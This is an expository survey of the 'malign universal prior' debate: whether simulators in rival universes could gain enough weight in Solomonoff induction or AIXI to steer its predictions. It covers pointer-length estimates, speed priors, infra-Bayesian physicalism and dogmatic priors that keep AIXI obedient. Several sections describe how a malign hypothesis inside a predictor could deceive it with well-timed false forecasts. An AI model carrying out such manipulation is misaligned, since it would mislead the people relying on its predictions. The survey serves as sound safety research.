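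A detail counts as evidence only if it is more likely for one kind of observer than for the other. Suppose ten people are in white rooms, nine of them simulated, and each has a different number from 1 to 10 on one hand. Someone who finds a 3 learns nothing about whether they are simulated, even though nobody else has a 3. The same is true of the humans' string if the aliens draw their guesses from the range of strings that natural sensors produce. An inductor that knows aliens feed 999 in every 1,000 inductors should put the chance that aliens are feeding it at 99.9%, whatever string it has received and even if no alien ever guesses the humans' string. The one-in-a-thousand chance of an exact match therefore gives the humans no protection, although a string that looked much more natural than the aliens' guesses would give them some.

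A serious objection to the principle is that people with the same experiences may have different evidence. Many philosophers think that a person's evidence depends partly on her surroundings. On this view, somebody who looks at real stars has evidence that the stars are real, while somebody who looks at simulated stars only seems to have such evidence. The original Predictorians would then have evidence that their copies lack, and would have no reason to hold the same credence as their copies.

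Carlsmith imagines an office worker who gets his science from a trustworthy world government. The government announces that future computers will run a billion simulations of the present, that these will leave out the stars to save computing power, and that the stars people see today are real. If the worker believes all of this, he should conclude that he is an original rather than a simulated copy. It seems arbitrary to believe the claim about computers but doubt the one about stars, since both come from the same source.

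But the simulated workers hear the same announcement, and for them the part about the stars is false. Carlsmith reports that Bostrom and Chalmers both answer the objection this way. Even if seeing two hands is ordinarily good evidence that one has two unsimulated hands, it stops being so once one learns that most people with such experiences are simulated. If aliens had put most human brains in vats overnight, nobody could be confident the next morning that theirs was not among them. I see no reason to treat the Adversarians' case as an exception, since they deliberately give the copies the same reasons for confidence as the originals.

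The claim that the copies exist is harder to defend if suspecting a simulation undermines one's own science, as Godfrey-Smith argued. Carlsmith therefore drops that claim and keeps only the constraint that nobody can be confident both that most observers like her are simulated and that she isn't. Someone who thinks there are 999,999 simulated observers for every real one can assign at most a one-in-a-million chance to being real in such a world.

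This leaves a very wide choice of credences. Suppose that before she thought about copies, a Predictorian gave 99% to being an original in a world with no copies, and 1% to being an original in a world with a billion copies. The principle rules out giving that 1% to being an original, because in the second world she would be a billion times as likely to be a copy. She can correct this by moving almost all of the 1% to being a copy, which gives her a credence of about 1% that she is one. But if she keeps the odds at 99 to 1 against a world with copies, given that she is an original, she must consider herself ten million times as likely to be a copy as an original. Carlsmith attributes the second approach to the philosopher Teruji Thomas, and thinks the first is also allowed.

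Applying the principle of indifference to the same billion copies can therefore give either 1% or 99.99999%. Kipping's calculation was of the first kind, so its result stayed below 50%. The second figure is right if a hypothesis gains credence in proportion to the number of observers it contains who share one's evidence, as the self-indication assumption in anthropic reasoning implies. The principle of indifference is a rule for dividing credence within a world that has copies, and it doesn't determine how likely that world is.

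### How many copies anyone would make

*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, disputes the number of copies rather than the principle. It points out that an advanced simulated civilisation might want to run its own simulations, and the people in those might do the same. Every layer uses computing power in base reality, which is finite, so the layers can't continue forever. When the computers there can't support another layer, every civilisation that depends on them may be shut down. Simulators who see this danger may also end any simulation whose inhabitants start to build their own. A civilisation that can't be sure it is in base reality therefore has a selfish reason never to start running simulations, and the paper concludes that advanced civilisations probably won't run conscious simulations on this scale.

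This reply is stronger against Bostrom than against Matolcsi or Taylor. A simulation of a civilisation's whole history may last until its inhabitants can simulate others, whereas a copy of an oracle needs to last only just past its answer. Zoos don't need computers to simulate their inhabitants, although a civilisation that suspects it is simulated might still worry about how much computing its simulators would need if it filled galaxies with zoos. The Adversarians could also stop every copy of Predictoria soon after the vote on settlement ships. They would still be at risk if their own simulators objected to how much computing they did, but they wouldn't have to fear an endless series of simulations above them.

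### Counting in an infinite universe

A share of observers makes sense only if their number is finite or there is an agreed way to define shares of an infinite total. Matolcsi mostly assumes an infinite universe, and he admits that a phrase such as "more simulated 21st centuries than real ones" has no definite meaning in one.

If there are infinitely many original Predictorias and infinitely many copies, the fraction that are copies depends on the order in which we count them. In an endless row of galaxies, each with one original and nine copies, counting galaxy by galaxy suggests that 90% are copies. But we can also pair each original with a different copy and have none of either left over, which suggests 50%, or match nine originals with each copy, which suggests 10%.

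Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's suggestion to draw a sphere, take the share of observers inside it who are simulated, and see what happens to that share as the sphere grows. In the row of galaxies, this restores the answer of 90%. Carlsmith warns that the method has significant problems in general. It also can't be used to compare Predictoria with Adversaria, because there is no distance between separate universes and so no sphere that contains both.

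Matolcsi avoids this problem by giving every moment of experience a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. As he understands it, the universal prior does this. He finds it very natural to weight universes by their simplicity, but "very wacky" to weight the moments within them by the length of a pointer. A friend of his who accepts this method once said that humanity must have greatly benefited everyone's souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because people near something so conspicuous are easier to point to. Matolcsi uses the method because he has no better one. The argument from numbers therefore still depends on the length of the pointer when the copies and the originals are in different universes.

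## What it costs to say where the observer is

If Predictoria and Adversaria share their laws, or if Adversaria's are so simple that they add almost nothing to a program, the comparison turns on how many bits it takes to find one observer. Let $u$ be the length of Predictoria's laws and starting conditions. We can split the pointer to an inductor in Predictoria into $m$ bits, which specify that the data come from something that makes decisions and not from a star or a patch of empty space, and $t$ bits, which specify the decision-maker. The rivals need $r$ bits for their own universe and its output channel and $w$ bits for their motive. They also have to choose Predictoria, and then the right decision-maker in it:

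$$\text{baseline:}\quad u + m + t \qquad\qquad \text{rival:}\quad r + w + u + t$$

Since $u$ and $t$ appear on both sides, the rival program is shorter if $r + w < m$. With shared laws, $r$ covers only Adversaria's starting conditions and the channel. The rivals save $m$ because they would have no reason to imitate a star. This saving is the part of the anthropic update that comes from location alone.

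### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth overlooked the saving at first because Adversaria's program also has to specify Predictoria's planet. He also thought $M$ weighed evidence correctly, so if it gave simulators a lot of weight, people should take them seriously too, and there would be no attack to worry about. By April 2025 he had partly changed his mind, after conversations with Kosoy, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University.

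In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth explains that nothing in Solomonoff induction favours the hypothesis that the inductor runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. The inductor therefore needs $m$ bits to account for the fact that its data come from sensors attached to a machine, which its builders never doubted. Wyeth regards this as a sort of mistake in the prior, which simulators could exploit.

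Kosoy's milkmaid comes from a story about the same mistake. Seven wizards summon the Holy One, a being of godlike intelligence, to repair a weakness in their cosmos. She soon understands the laws of their world, which are simple and give no sign of simulators. But she can't explain why she woke up as the Holy One and not as a wizard, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. Simulators who wanted to influence the Holy One would explain it, so she sets out to do what they want. Most people would find her question odd, since whoever the wizards summoned would be the Holy One.

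Wyeth thinks $m$ can't be much larger than the length of Adversaria's laws, because intelligent life fills Adversaria. A program that already contains Adversaria therefore needs only a few more bits, $c$, to define intelligence as whatever has taken the place over. A baseline program could use the same definition by running Adversaria, identifying what sort of thing fills it, and looking for the same sort of thing in Predictoria, without any simulators. The rivals' lead is therefore at most $c$ bits, minus whatever they need for the channel and the motive. This is weak protection unless $c$ is very small, because a lead of 20 bits still means odds of about a million to one. The argument also depends on intelligence in one universe being similar enough to intelligence in another for a short program to recognise it.

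Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to intelligent design. A dualist, who thinks her mind is separate from the physical world, finds it unlikely that she should be a conscious being rather than a rock. She concludes that a conscious being may have made the universe and taken a personal interest in her, and that she should obey this being in case it overturns the natural order to punish her. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists", and notes that Descartes did in a sense try to argue this. Wyeth used to think that Occam's razor defeated both arguments. He now thinks this kind of argument is stronger for Solomonoff induction than for people, because an inductor that uses $M$ does start out like the dualist.

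People also count it in evolution's favour that it explains how thinking beings arise from matter. Kosoy and Appel point out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that an agent that stands outside its world can't do the same. It takes its own existence as given, so it doesn't need a theory of its origins. Under $M$, containing reasoners adds to a universe's weight only if it makes the right reasoner easier to point to.

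One of Wyeth's remaining doubts is about how many bits it takes to specify a very late time. A plain timestamp grows by only one bit each time the elapsed time doubles. If simulators need a million times as long as Predictoria took to produce its inductor, their timestamp is only about 20 bits longer than the one for baseline physics. But if they had to try $2^{500}$ candidate universes one after another before they found Predictoria, a plain timestamp would take at least 500 bits. They would then have to rely on a late time that happens to have a short description, or on a trigger.

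A reader of Wyeth's post asked whether there could be an Adversaria in Predictoria's own future. It would have records of the data that people once fed to the inductor, and could copy them to a place that is easier to point to and add a false continuation. It would share Predictoria's laws and starting conditions and would not need to simulate anyone, so its program would only need a shorter pointer than the original. An inductor that gave that program most of the weight would be wrong about its next observation, even though nobody had run a copy of Predictoria.

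### One user or many

Steiner tried to estimate the length of the pointers. He had expected the rivals to lose, because there seemed to be too few simple worlds to manipulate so many complicated ones, but his estimates favoured the rivals. Someone who lives for 80 years and takes in ten million bits a second has roughly $10^{16}$ bits of experience for a program to reproduce. The Earth has about $10^{51}$ electrons, so a program that listed their states would be far longer than the experience itself. To be shorter than the experience, a program has to state the laws of a whole universe, which may take only a few hundred bits, and then pick out the person.

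Suppose it takes $a$ bits to describe the observer's kind of body or computer and how to read data from it, and $N$ things in Predictoria fit that description, each with different memories. It takes another $\log_2 N$ bits to pick out one of them. The rivals choose from everybody who uses universal induction in any universe. Steiner factors this choice into the choice of Predictoria, which costs about $u$ bits, and the choice of one of the $n$ users who live there:

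$$\text{physics:}\quad u + a + \log_2 N \qquad\qquad \text{rivals:}\quad r + u + \log_2 n$$

He gives no figure for the motive, so we leave out $w$. He thinks the two universes are about equally complicated and the rivals' rules for reading off the data are only a little simpler. If we treat both as equal, $r = u + a$ and the rivals lead by $\log_2(N/n) - u$ bits.

If one person uses universal induction once in the history of the universe, $n$ is 1, and the rivals save the full $\log_2 N$ bits, which Steiner was confident is much larger than $u$. If everybody like her uses it, $N/n$ is 1, and the rivals' program is $u$ bits longer than the physics program. Even if use is widespread, the rivals can concentrate on an unusual user, such as the first person to come across a way of computing $M$ and base a crucial decision on it, which makes $n$ small again. Steiner was about 85% confident in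 this conclusion. He thought some clever way of writing the laws of physics around the observer might still give physics the shorter program.

The size of $N$ depends on what we count. A reader objected that our observable universe contains about $10^{185}$ Planck volumes, the smallest regions that current physics can describe, so about 615 bits would specify any place in it and another 200 or so would specify the time. Steiner replied that this works in a classical universe, but that in a quantum universe the program also has to specify a branch. By his estimate, a few years of listening to a Geiger counter produce enough versions of a person that specifying one takes $10^8$ bits.

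But the branches multiply the users as well. If a city splits into $2^{10^8}$ versions, the one person there who uses universal induction splits into about as many, each with different data, and the rivals have to specify which of them they are imitating. The branches then cancel out of $N/n$, and only the number of similar observers per user within a branch remains. If there are a hundred billion people for each user, this ratio contributes about 37 bits, far less than the few hundred that Steiner allows for $u$. On his other assumptions, baseline physics then has the shorter program even with a single user per branch.

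The rivals could still win if $a$ is much larger than the number of bits they need for their own channel. Steiner puts a simple computer at under a few thousand bits, and a human being at about $10^8$ bits of functional DNA. But evolution produces human bodies without adding to the program, and the program could identify people by what they do instead of by their genes. How many bits that takes is uncertain for the same reason that $m$ is.

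### Removing the bridge rules

Kosoy and Appel call the rules that link a physical theory to an agent's experience *bridge rules*. Some turn the basic quantities of physics into the pixels a camera records, and others turn the agent's commands into movements of a robot's arm. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to specify than the laws of physics. In their version of the attack, the simulators gain their advantage by giving a copy simpler bridge rules than the original has.

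Kosoy and Appel argue that a kilobyte of bridge rules can matter even though an inductor makes only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes before learning them, because that limit on mistakes doesn't help against a hypothesis that predicts well until a chosen moment. Five hundred bits may mean few mistakes, but they correspond to a probability ratio of $2^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$. Practical agents may also learn far more slowly than the ideal. For example, a six-digit password takes only 20 bits to describe, but an agent guessing it may need a million attempts.

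The same separation between agent and world distorts other predictions. "Every pixel goes black" is a short description of a camera's output, but describing the same event in terms of atoms takes many more words. For such an agent, a hypothesis in which nature behaves differently after the first black frame is therefore only a few bits longer, so the agent may be quite unsure what will happen if somebody throws a towel over the camera. The same bias would favour simulators who intervene after some simple observation.

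Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to do without bridge rules. Its hypotheses are joint beliefs about the state of the physical world and what programs output. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst of them. Kosoy and Appel then use a procedure they call the bridge transform to work out which programs the world runs.

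Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for an unlit one, a total of 0.4. That overlap is the part of the lamp's behaviour that doesn't depend on the program, and the probability that the world isn't running the program is at most 0.4. The transform gives no upper limit on what the world computes, because closer observation could always reveal more computations.

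The agent knows its own source code, so it can ask where the world runs that code and on what inputs. It needs no bits to rule out stars and dust clouds, because they don't run the code. A simulator's copies of the agent do run it, but the simulator can no longer gain anything by offering a bridge that takes fewer bits to specify.

This removes only one source of the rivals' advantage. Kosoy and Appel accept that attacks are still possible but no longer expect the malign hypotheses to be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. A rival universe with simpler laws than Predictoria's could still have more weight. Taylor's simulation warfare doesn't depend on bridge rules either, though it might be less effective because, on Kosoy and Appel's provisional definition, a selfish agent judges a world by how its best-off copy fares, so the number of copies alone wouldn't sway it.

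They hope to handle the remaining danger by acting only on a consensus among hypotheses. Kosoy has sketched a method of this kind for a predictor that can ask a human for the right answer. Let $\epsilon$ be the most weight the malign hypotheses could have and $\delta$ the least the true one could have. The predictor answers if one answer leads by more than $\epsilon$ or if no surviving hypothesis disagrees, and otherwise it asks the human. The number of questions is roughly $\log(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$. Christiano thought $\epsilon/\delta$ could well be $2^{100}$ or more, which would mean about $10^{30}$ questions. If physicalism brought the ratio down to a few thousand, the method might be practical.

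Another of Kosoy's proposals keeps the bridge rules but penalises long ones only lightly. The physics would still come from a prior that favours short programs, but the bridge rules would come from a large, randomly connected finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Elaborate bridge rules would then be normal, and a simulator would gain little by simplifying them.

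Christiano raised the possibility of a "giant" universe that runs every program and leaves the automaton to pick out the right one. Kosoy replied that this would be far less likely than specifying the program in the physics. By her formula, an automaton with 1,000 states has about a $10^{-300}$ chance of containing the parts that pick out a given 100-bit program, whereas the physics has about a $10^{-30}$ chance of specifying that program. Christiano was still wary, because bridge rules are only one way a universal prior goes predictably wrong, and an attacker could exploit any remaining error. Kosoy thought most biases would be harmless, because attackers from the universes that a biased prior favours would tend to share the bias and aim at universes of the same kind.

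Kosoy and Christiano also disagreed about what a large advantage for the rivals would mean. Kosoy argued that if our universe's laws turned out to be much more compressible as part of a malign simulation, we would very probably be in one. Christiano didn't think this followed. He said that the simplest program that predicts well on somebody's computer may well work out which parts of reality matter for its predictions, but that doesn't mean reality works that way. On his view, an inductor could give most of the weight to simulators, and the people who built it could still be right to believe in baseline physics.

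Infra-Bayesian physicalism is also unfinished. Kosoy and Appel haven't defined a natural simplicity prior for its hypotheses yet, so nobody can calculate how much weight a rival would have. The theory also implies that a selfish agent must treat its own death as the worst possible outcome and always count an extra copy of itself as an improvement. Kosoy and Appel find this odd and aren't sure what to do about it.

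An inductor that uses $M$ would have trouble learning physicalism. Writing the physicalist prior as a program requires the agent's source code, which is long for a highly intelligent agent. Kosoy suspects that the inductor might arrive at physicalism by finding a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist reasoner, but this reasoner would have its own goals, which could be just as dangerous.

### Agents that predict their own actions

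A less drastic change starts from AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that predicts with a version of $M$ and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI treats the world like a video game that it watches on a screen and controls with buttons. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as part of the sequence to be explained. A single program then has to output both the agent's actions and its observations.

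Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail at a trivial task. In their example, the environment returns each of the agent's actions as its next observation. For some sequences of actions that no computer could generate, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole sequence of observations falls to zero. This failure occurs because some programs stop printing, so $M$'s probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure. They prefer reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like itself.

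None of this removes the rivals' advantage, or even the part of it that comes from $m$. A program for joint AIXI still has to specify which actions and observations in the universe to print, and one that runs Adversaria can print both. Reflective AIXI can represent a world that contains itself, but such a world gets no extra weight for that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents of this type that favour simple universes, where a universe is whatever produces one agent's actions and observations. These agents also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Such an agent might respond differently to a simulator, but the simulator's program would be no longer than before.

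### The choice of universal machine

Every program length in these comparisons depends on the choice of universal machine, and changing the machine can shift the lengths without limit. Suppose the baseline program has 1,000 bits on some ordinary machine and the rival program has 900, so the rival leads by a factor of $2^{100}$. Another machine reads one extra bit first. It runs the baseline program if the bit is 0 and behaves like the old machine if the bit is 1. The baseline program now takes one bit and the rival program 901, so the baseline leads by a factor of $2^{900}$.

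Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the ratio between the probabilities two machines give the same sequence can be "literally anything". The invariance theorem doesn't rule this out, because its constant can be as large as we like.

Less contrived choices can also matter a great deal. The shortest and longest Game of Life programs on Xu's list differ by 720 bits, while Steiner allowed only a few hundred bits for all the laws of a universe.

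A much smaller shift can be enough to control an agent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how to choose a machine that makes AIXI follow any computable policy. The machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of hypotheses while the agent obeys, but never rewards it again once it disobeys. They call this outcome hell, and the prior dogmatic. An obedient agent never sees evidence against hell, because this environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations as long as it obeys. If the agent can always expect more than a thousandth of the maximum reward from obeying, a shift of about 10 bits is enough to keep it obedient. The threat is very similar to that of a simulator who punishes disobedience, except that it comes entirely from the choice of machine.

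A privileged machine would settle the matter, but nobody has found one. Leike and Hutter describe Müller's attempt. He let machines imitate one another at random, with shorter imitations more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over the machines, but found that none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. But someone must still choose the standard machine, and the restriction might not even exclude dogmatic machines, since building in a simple policy takes only a fairly short program.

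Sterkenburg denies that there is a universal prior. Such a prior would have to learn every computable pattern and be computable, and an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that nothing can do both. If we no longer require the prior to be computable, every version of $M$ learns every computable pattern, whichever machine defines it, so success at learning gives no reason to prefer one machine. Sterkenburg thinks that arguments for a "most natural" machine look like arguments for a particular inductive bias, meaning an assumption about what the world is like.

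The Predictorians would probably choose a machine that looks simple to them, because their laws make some kinds of computation easy to build. A reader of Wyeth's post pointed out that this might make their universe look more complicated than it is, and that rivals who foresaw this could target them. The Predictorians could protect themselves with a machine that has their physics built in, like the one that reads an extra bit. Baseline physics would then come out simpler, but only because they had decided beforehand that it was simple.

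## What limits on computation do to the inference

The universal prior $M$ ignores running time, which helps the hypothesis that a rival civilisation is running the simulation. The program for that hypothesis has to simulate a universe until life evolves and builds computers, and then run Predictoria on those computers, in order to output what one camera recorded. An inductor that also counted running time would penalise the hypothesis for this computation.

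Counting running time would penalise baseline physics too, because the baseline program runs the whole of Predictoria's universe, including stars the camera never films, to print the same recording. It would therefore favour baseline physics only if the rival's program takes much longer.

### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind, the speed prior, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). It uses a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, every program $p$ of up to $i$ bits gets $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, where $|p|$ is its length. Shorter programs get more time, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. The speed prior halves the weight with every phase:

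$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The inner sum covers the programs that print $x$ in phase $i$. A slow program prints $x$ only in late phases, so it adds little. Schmidhuber chose the weights so that all outputs that take more than $t$ steps to compute have a total probability roughly proportional to $1/t$.

A variant studied by Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, is easier to calculate with. It divides each program's usual weight by $t(p,x)$, the number of steps the program takes to print $x$:

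$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Each doubling of the running time now costs as much as one extra bit of program, and a hypothesis that takes $2^{30}$ times as many steps loses 30 bits. Suppose the baseline program has 1,000 bits and runs for $2^{100}$ steps, while the rival's has 980 bits and runs for $2^{130}$. (These numbers are invented.)

| Prior | Baseline, in bits | Rival, in bits | Which weighs more |
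|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 1,000 | 980 | rival, about a million to 1 |
| $S_{Kt}$ | 1,000 + 100 | 980 + 130 | baseline, about 1,000 to 1 |
| Schmidhuber's $S$ | 2,000 + 100 | 1,960 + 130 | rival, about 1,000 to 1 |

The result in the last row differs because, as Filan and colleagues show, Schmidhuber's original prior gives a program a weight of about $2^{-2|p|}/t$. This doubles the penalty for length, so the rival's 20-bit advantage in length becomes 40 bits and outweighs the 30 bits it loses on time.

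Either speed prior would barely weaken Dai's version of the argument. His Adversarians share Predictoria's laws and rebuild the planet out of ordinary matter. If their program has to run a universe of the same size for ten times as long, the added penalty is only about 3.3 bits. The baseline would gain more if a fast program could compute Predictoria's planet without the rest of the universe, but that program would have to describe the planet's starting condition directly instead of letting it evolve, which would probably take a great many bits.

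Limits on computation affect the rival civilisations in Christiano's argument more, because they have to search for their targets. Schmidhuber points out that someone who runs every computable universe inside her own can simulate each one with only a constant-factor slowdown. But his procedure may need about $2^{500}$ steps for each step of a universe whose program has 500 bits, and $S_{Kt}$ would turn that into a 500-bit penalty.

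The rivals can do better by sampling universes at random until they find one with an important inductor. If one universe in $2^{40}$ qualifies, weighted by $M$, they must run about $2^{40}$ of them. The search shortens the explanation by 40 bits, which is their anthropic update, but adds 40 bits of running time, so the two cancel under $S_{Kt}$. Cohen's direct program, which makes the same update without a civilisation, has the same problem. The rivals keep only the part of the update that comes from location, since they can see every place in Predictoria from one run. To keep the rest, they would have to find important inductors without running the universes that contain them.

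The speed prior also has drawbacks. Schmidhuber defends it by imagining a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes and has to economise on computing. A Predictorian who accepts this argument would already believe that somebody is running her universe, though not that they want anything from her. She would also have to accept some odd predictions. Under plausible assumptions about how long each step takes to compute, the chance that her universe will last $2^n$ times as long as it already has is at most $2^{-n}$, and apparently random events such as radioactive decay must follow some short, fast algorithm.

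An agent who uses the speed prior would also not expect to discover a deeper explanation. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes the speed prior as the most conservative of the three priors it compares, because the speed prior treats the best compression found so far as essentially final. The rival-simulation hypothesis is supposed to be a shorter but slower explanation than the one people already have, so the speed prior is biased against it. That bias may not be justified, since nobody knows whether the universe runs on as little computation as possible.

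### Reasoning about simulators without running them

Taylor considered the speed prior as a defence against simulation warfare. She wanted the inductor to model the human in the sealed room without bringing in aliens, and the speed prior would penalise the hypothesis that Earth is in a zoo because of the large universe around the zoo. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, she doubts that this would work, because a hypothesis doesn't have to represent that universe explicitly. A program could use abstract reasoning to estimate how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo, and such a program might be both short and fast.

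She suggests, for example, a hypothesis in which the observations come from running something like a logical inductor on the laws of physics. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. Given the laws, it could estimate how often civilisations build zoos without tracking any individual civilisation, much as a physicist can predict that a gas will fill a box without tracking its molecules.

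A reader of her post objected that the abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would make the zoo's sensors show. He also couldn't see why a zoo Earth under alien control should have more weight than an Earth nobody controls, unless the idea was to add up the weights of many possible zoos.

I think the reader's first point is strong against Taylor's own example, in which the aliens insert a particular manipulative message, because general knowledge about civilisations won't reveal the exact text. But a rival may need much less. Matolcsi's oracle only had to forecast whether the President would approve, and guessing which way most simulators leaned was enough for that. Abstract reasoning could produce such a guess with little computation. His second point remains, because a fast reasoner that gives zoos little credence will fit the past data just as well,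 and nobody has shown that such a reasoner needs a longer program.

Taylor also mentions a much harsher penalty. Christiano had suggested that neural networks are probably benign if every step of their computation needs its own parameter, so that they cannot reuse a learned rule elsewhere. The penalty then grows with every step of reasoning, whether about aliens or anything else, which would make such a network a poor way to predict what somebody will say after a year of thought.

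### A strict limit on running time

An inductor can exclude slow programs instead of penalising them. A reader of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* recommended giving equal weight to all programs of a fixed length $N$ that finish within $T$ steps. Such an inductor is computable, and its total error exceeds that of any predictor $P$ within these limits by at most about $K(P)$ bits.

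Another reader answered that a limit on computing time will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second performs about $3 \times 10^{25}$ in a year. Schmidhuber quotes a physical limit of $10^{51}$ operations per second for each kilogram of matter, and an exact simulation of one kilogram for one second might need about that many. No inductor that the Predictorians could build would finish running their laws from the beginning of the universe to the present.

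The limit therefore rules out both Adversaria and baseline physics, at least as universes to be run in full. The remaining programs are approximations, rules of thumb and perhaps reasoners. The first reader didn't mind, because he wanted a predictor that worked, and most of science consists of approximations. The second replied that when scientists compare two theories, they count the complexity of the theories, not of the approximations used to work out their consequences. He expected a time-limited inductor to search through a vast number of programs until it found a better induction algorithm, which might have goals of its own.

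They disagreed about whether the error bound excludes this, and the sceptic offered to "maybe pay \$400" for a post explaining how it could. Kosoy and Appel's objection to relying on such bounds applies here too, because a deceiver needs only one confidently wrong forecast and the bound allows many. If the best honest program within the limits is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows about a hundred forecasts that give 99.9% probability to the wrong answer.

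### Whether the simulators can know whom they are influencing

In 2024 nostalgebraist raised a more basic difficulty. Christiano's simulators are supposed to look for people who make decisions with the universal prior, but no one in a computable universe can compute that prior. If its users live in a universe where computation has no such limits, the simulators can't simulate them. If the users live in a computable universe, they must use something else, perhaps an approximation, and it isn't clear that influencing $M$ would influence the approximation.

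nostalgebraist expected any approximation worth using to favour fast programs, because nobody wants to wait for a program to run irrelevant galaxies before it answers. The simulators' universe is exactly such a program. They can influence $M$ but can't work out what it says, while they might work out what a practical predictor says but can't influence it.

Their simulation would also lag behind events in their own universe. If they simulate a predictor that considers their universe among its hypotheses, the simulation contains a copy of their universe, which contains a copy of their simulation, and each layer runs more slowly than the one around it. By the time the simulation shows the predictor reading from a place they control, the corresponding moment in their own history is long past. They could guess that the predictor will use the same place again, but they would still have to forecast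 what would be useful to write there.

More generally, nostalgebraist doubted that one candidate in a search could steer it. A candidate that modelled the search well enough to steer it could presumably also compute what the search would find. The searcher could then discard the other candidates and use that one. If the simulators have a shortcut to the predictor's answers, the predictor ought to be using that shortcut itself.

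One reader replied that influencing a system often takes much less computation than simulating it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what will make officials trust her and where her colleagues are weak, without building a copy of the government and its experts. A critic pointed out that the other nine can make the same guesses. The reader answered that this only makes it a game in which everyone moves at once, and that some people are better at such games than others.

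The reply works only if the predictor wastes computing power. The same reader conceded that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing power would be safe, because no hypothesis could out-predict the alternatives. $M$ is as wasteful as a predictor can be, since it runs every program with no time limit. Practical predictors are somewhere in between, and nobody has measured how much scope they leave for one hypothesis to out-predict the others.

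The simulators also need to judge their influence, which depends on their universe's share of the total weight that $M$ gives a recording. They can never know this share, because $M$ is uncomputable. But anyone can approximate $M$ from below, so they can know roughly how much weight their own universe contributes. They could then guess that its share is large and consider the attempt worth a small part of their resources.

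Finally, the simulators need somebody to influence. Another reader imagined a universe that follows ordinary computable laws until an app appears on somebody's phone and gives the next bit of any sequence according to an ideal prior. The simulators could compute this universe's history up to the first answer, and could work out what would follow from either a 0 or a 1. They could no longer work out what happens once it depended on a further answer. So nostalgebraist's two options don't cover every case, though the one they miss is strange.

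The same discussion considered whether it is safe to treat the simulators' approximation of $M$ as exact. Theorists often ignore a small complication and correct for it afterwards. nostalgebraist replied that some small complications change the whole result. The thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing takes up almost no space, but leaving it out gives the wrong forces on the wing. The simulators' approximation might be a complication of this kind. Because their universe is itself inside $M$, the approximation must contain a cruder approximation, which must contain one cruder still, and the errors could grow at each level.

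The reader who had defended the simulators gave the example of chess programs, which have to model an opponent who is modelling them. These programs play well even if they assume that moves far ahead are random, so crude models of the deeper levels are sometimes good enough. But chess has fixed rules and a known opponent, and the simulators would have neither.

### When each side can predict the other

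The circle remains even if everyone has unlimited computing power. The inductor's forecast depends on what the simulators will do, which in turn depends on the forecast. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with the game Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the result and switched. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither finishes.

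Their solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program can consult about any other, including programs that consult the same oracle. Given a program and a number $p$, the oracle says yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle avoids contradictions by randomising some of its answers. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of a program that asks the oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle says. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, and the oracle would be wrong. Always saying no would also be wrong. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to say yes or no with equal probability, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.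 Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle gives consistent answers to all such questions at once. Players who consult it reach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses one oracle, shared by all the players, to stop the same regress in games with many moves.

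No one could build a reflective oracle, but it is less powerful than it sounds. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that at least one such oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on each answer, though there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Because the oracle can answer at random, it can't be used to decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. $M$'s forecasts are also limit computable, so a reasoner who could use $M$ would not need a wholly different kind of power to use a reflective oracle.

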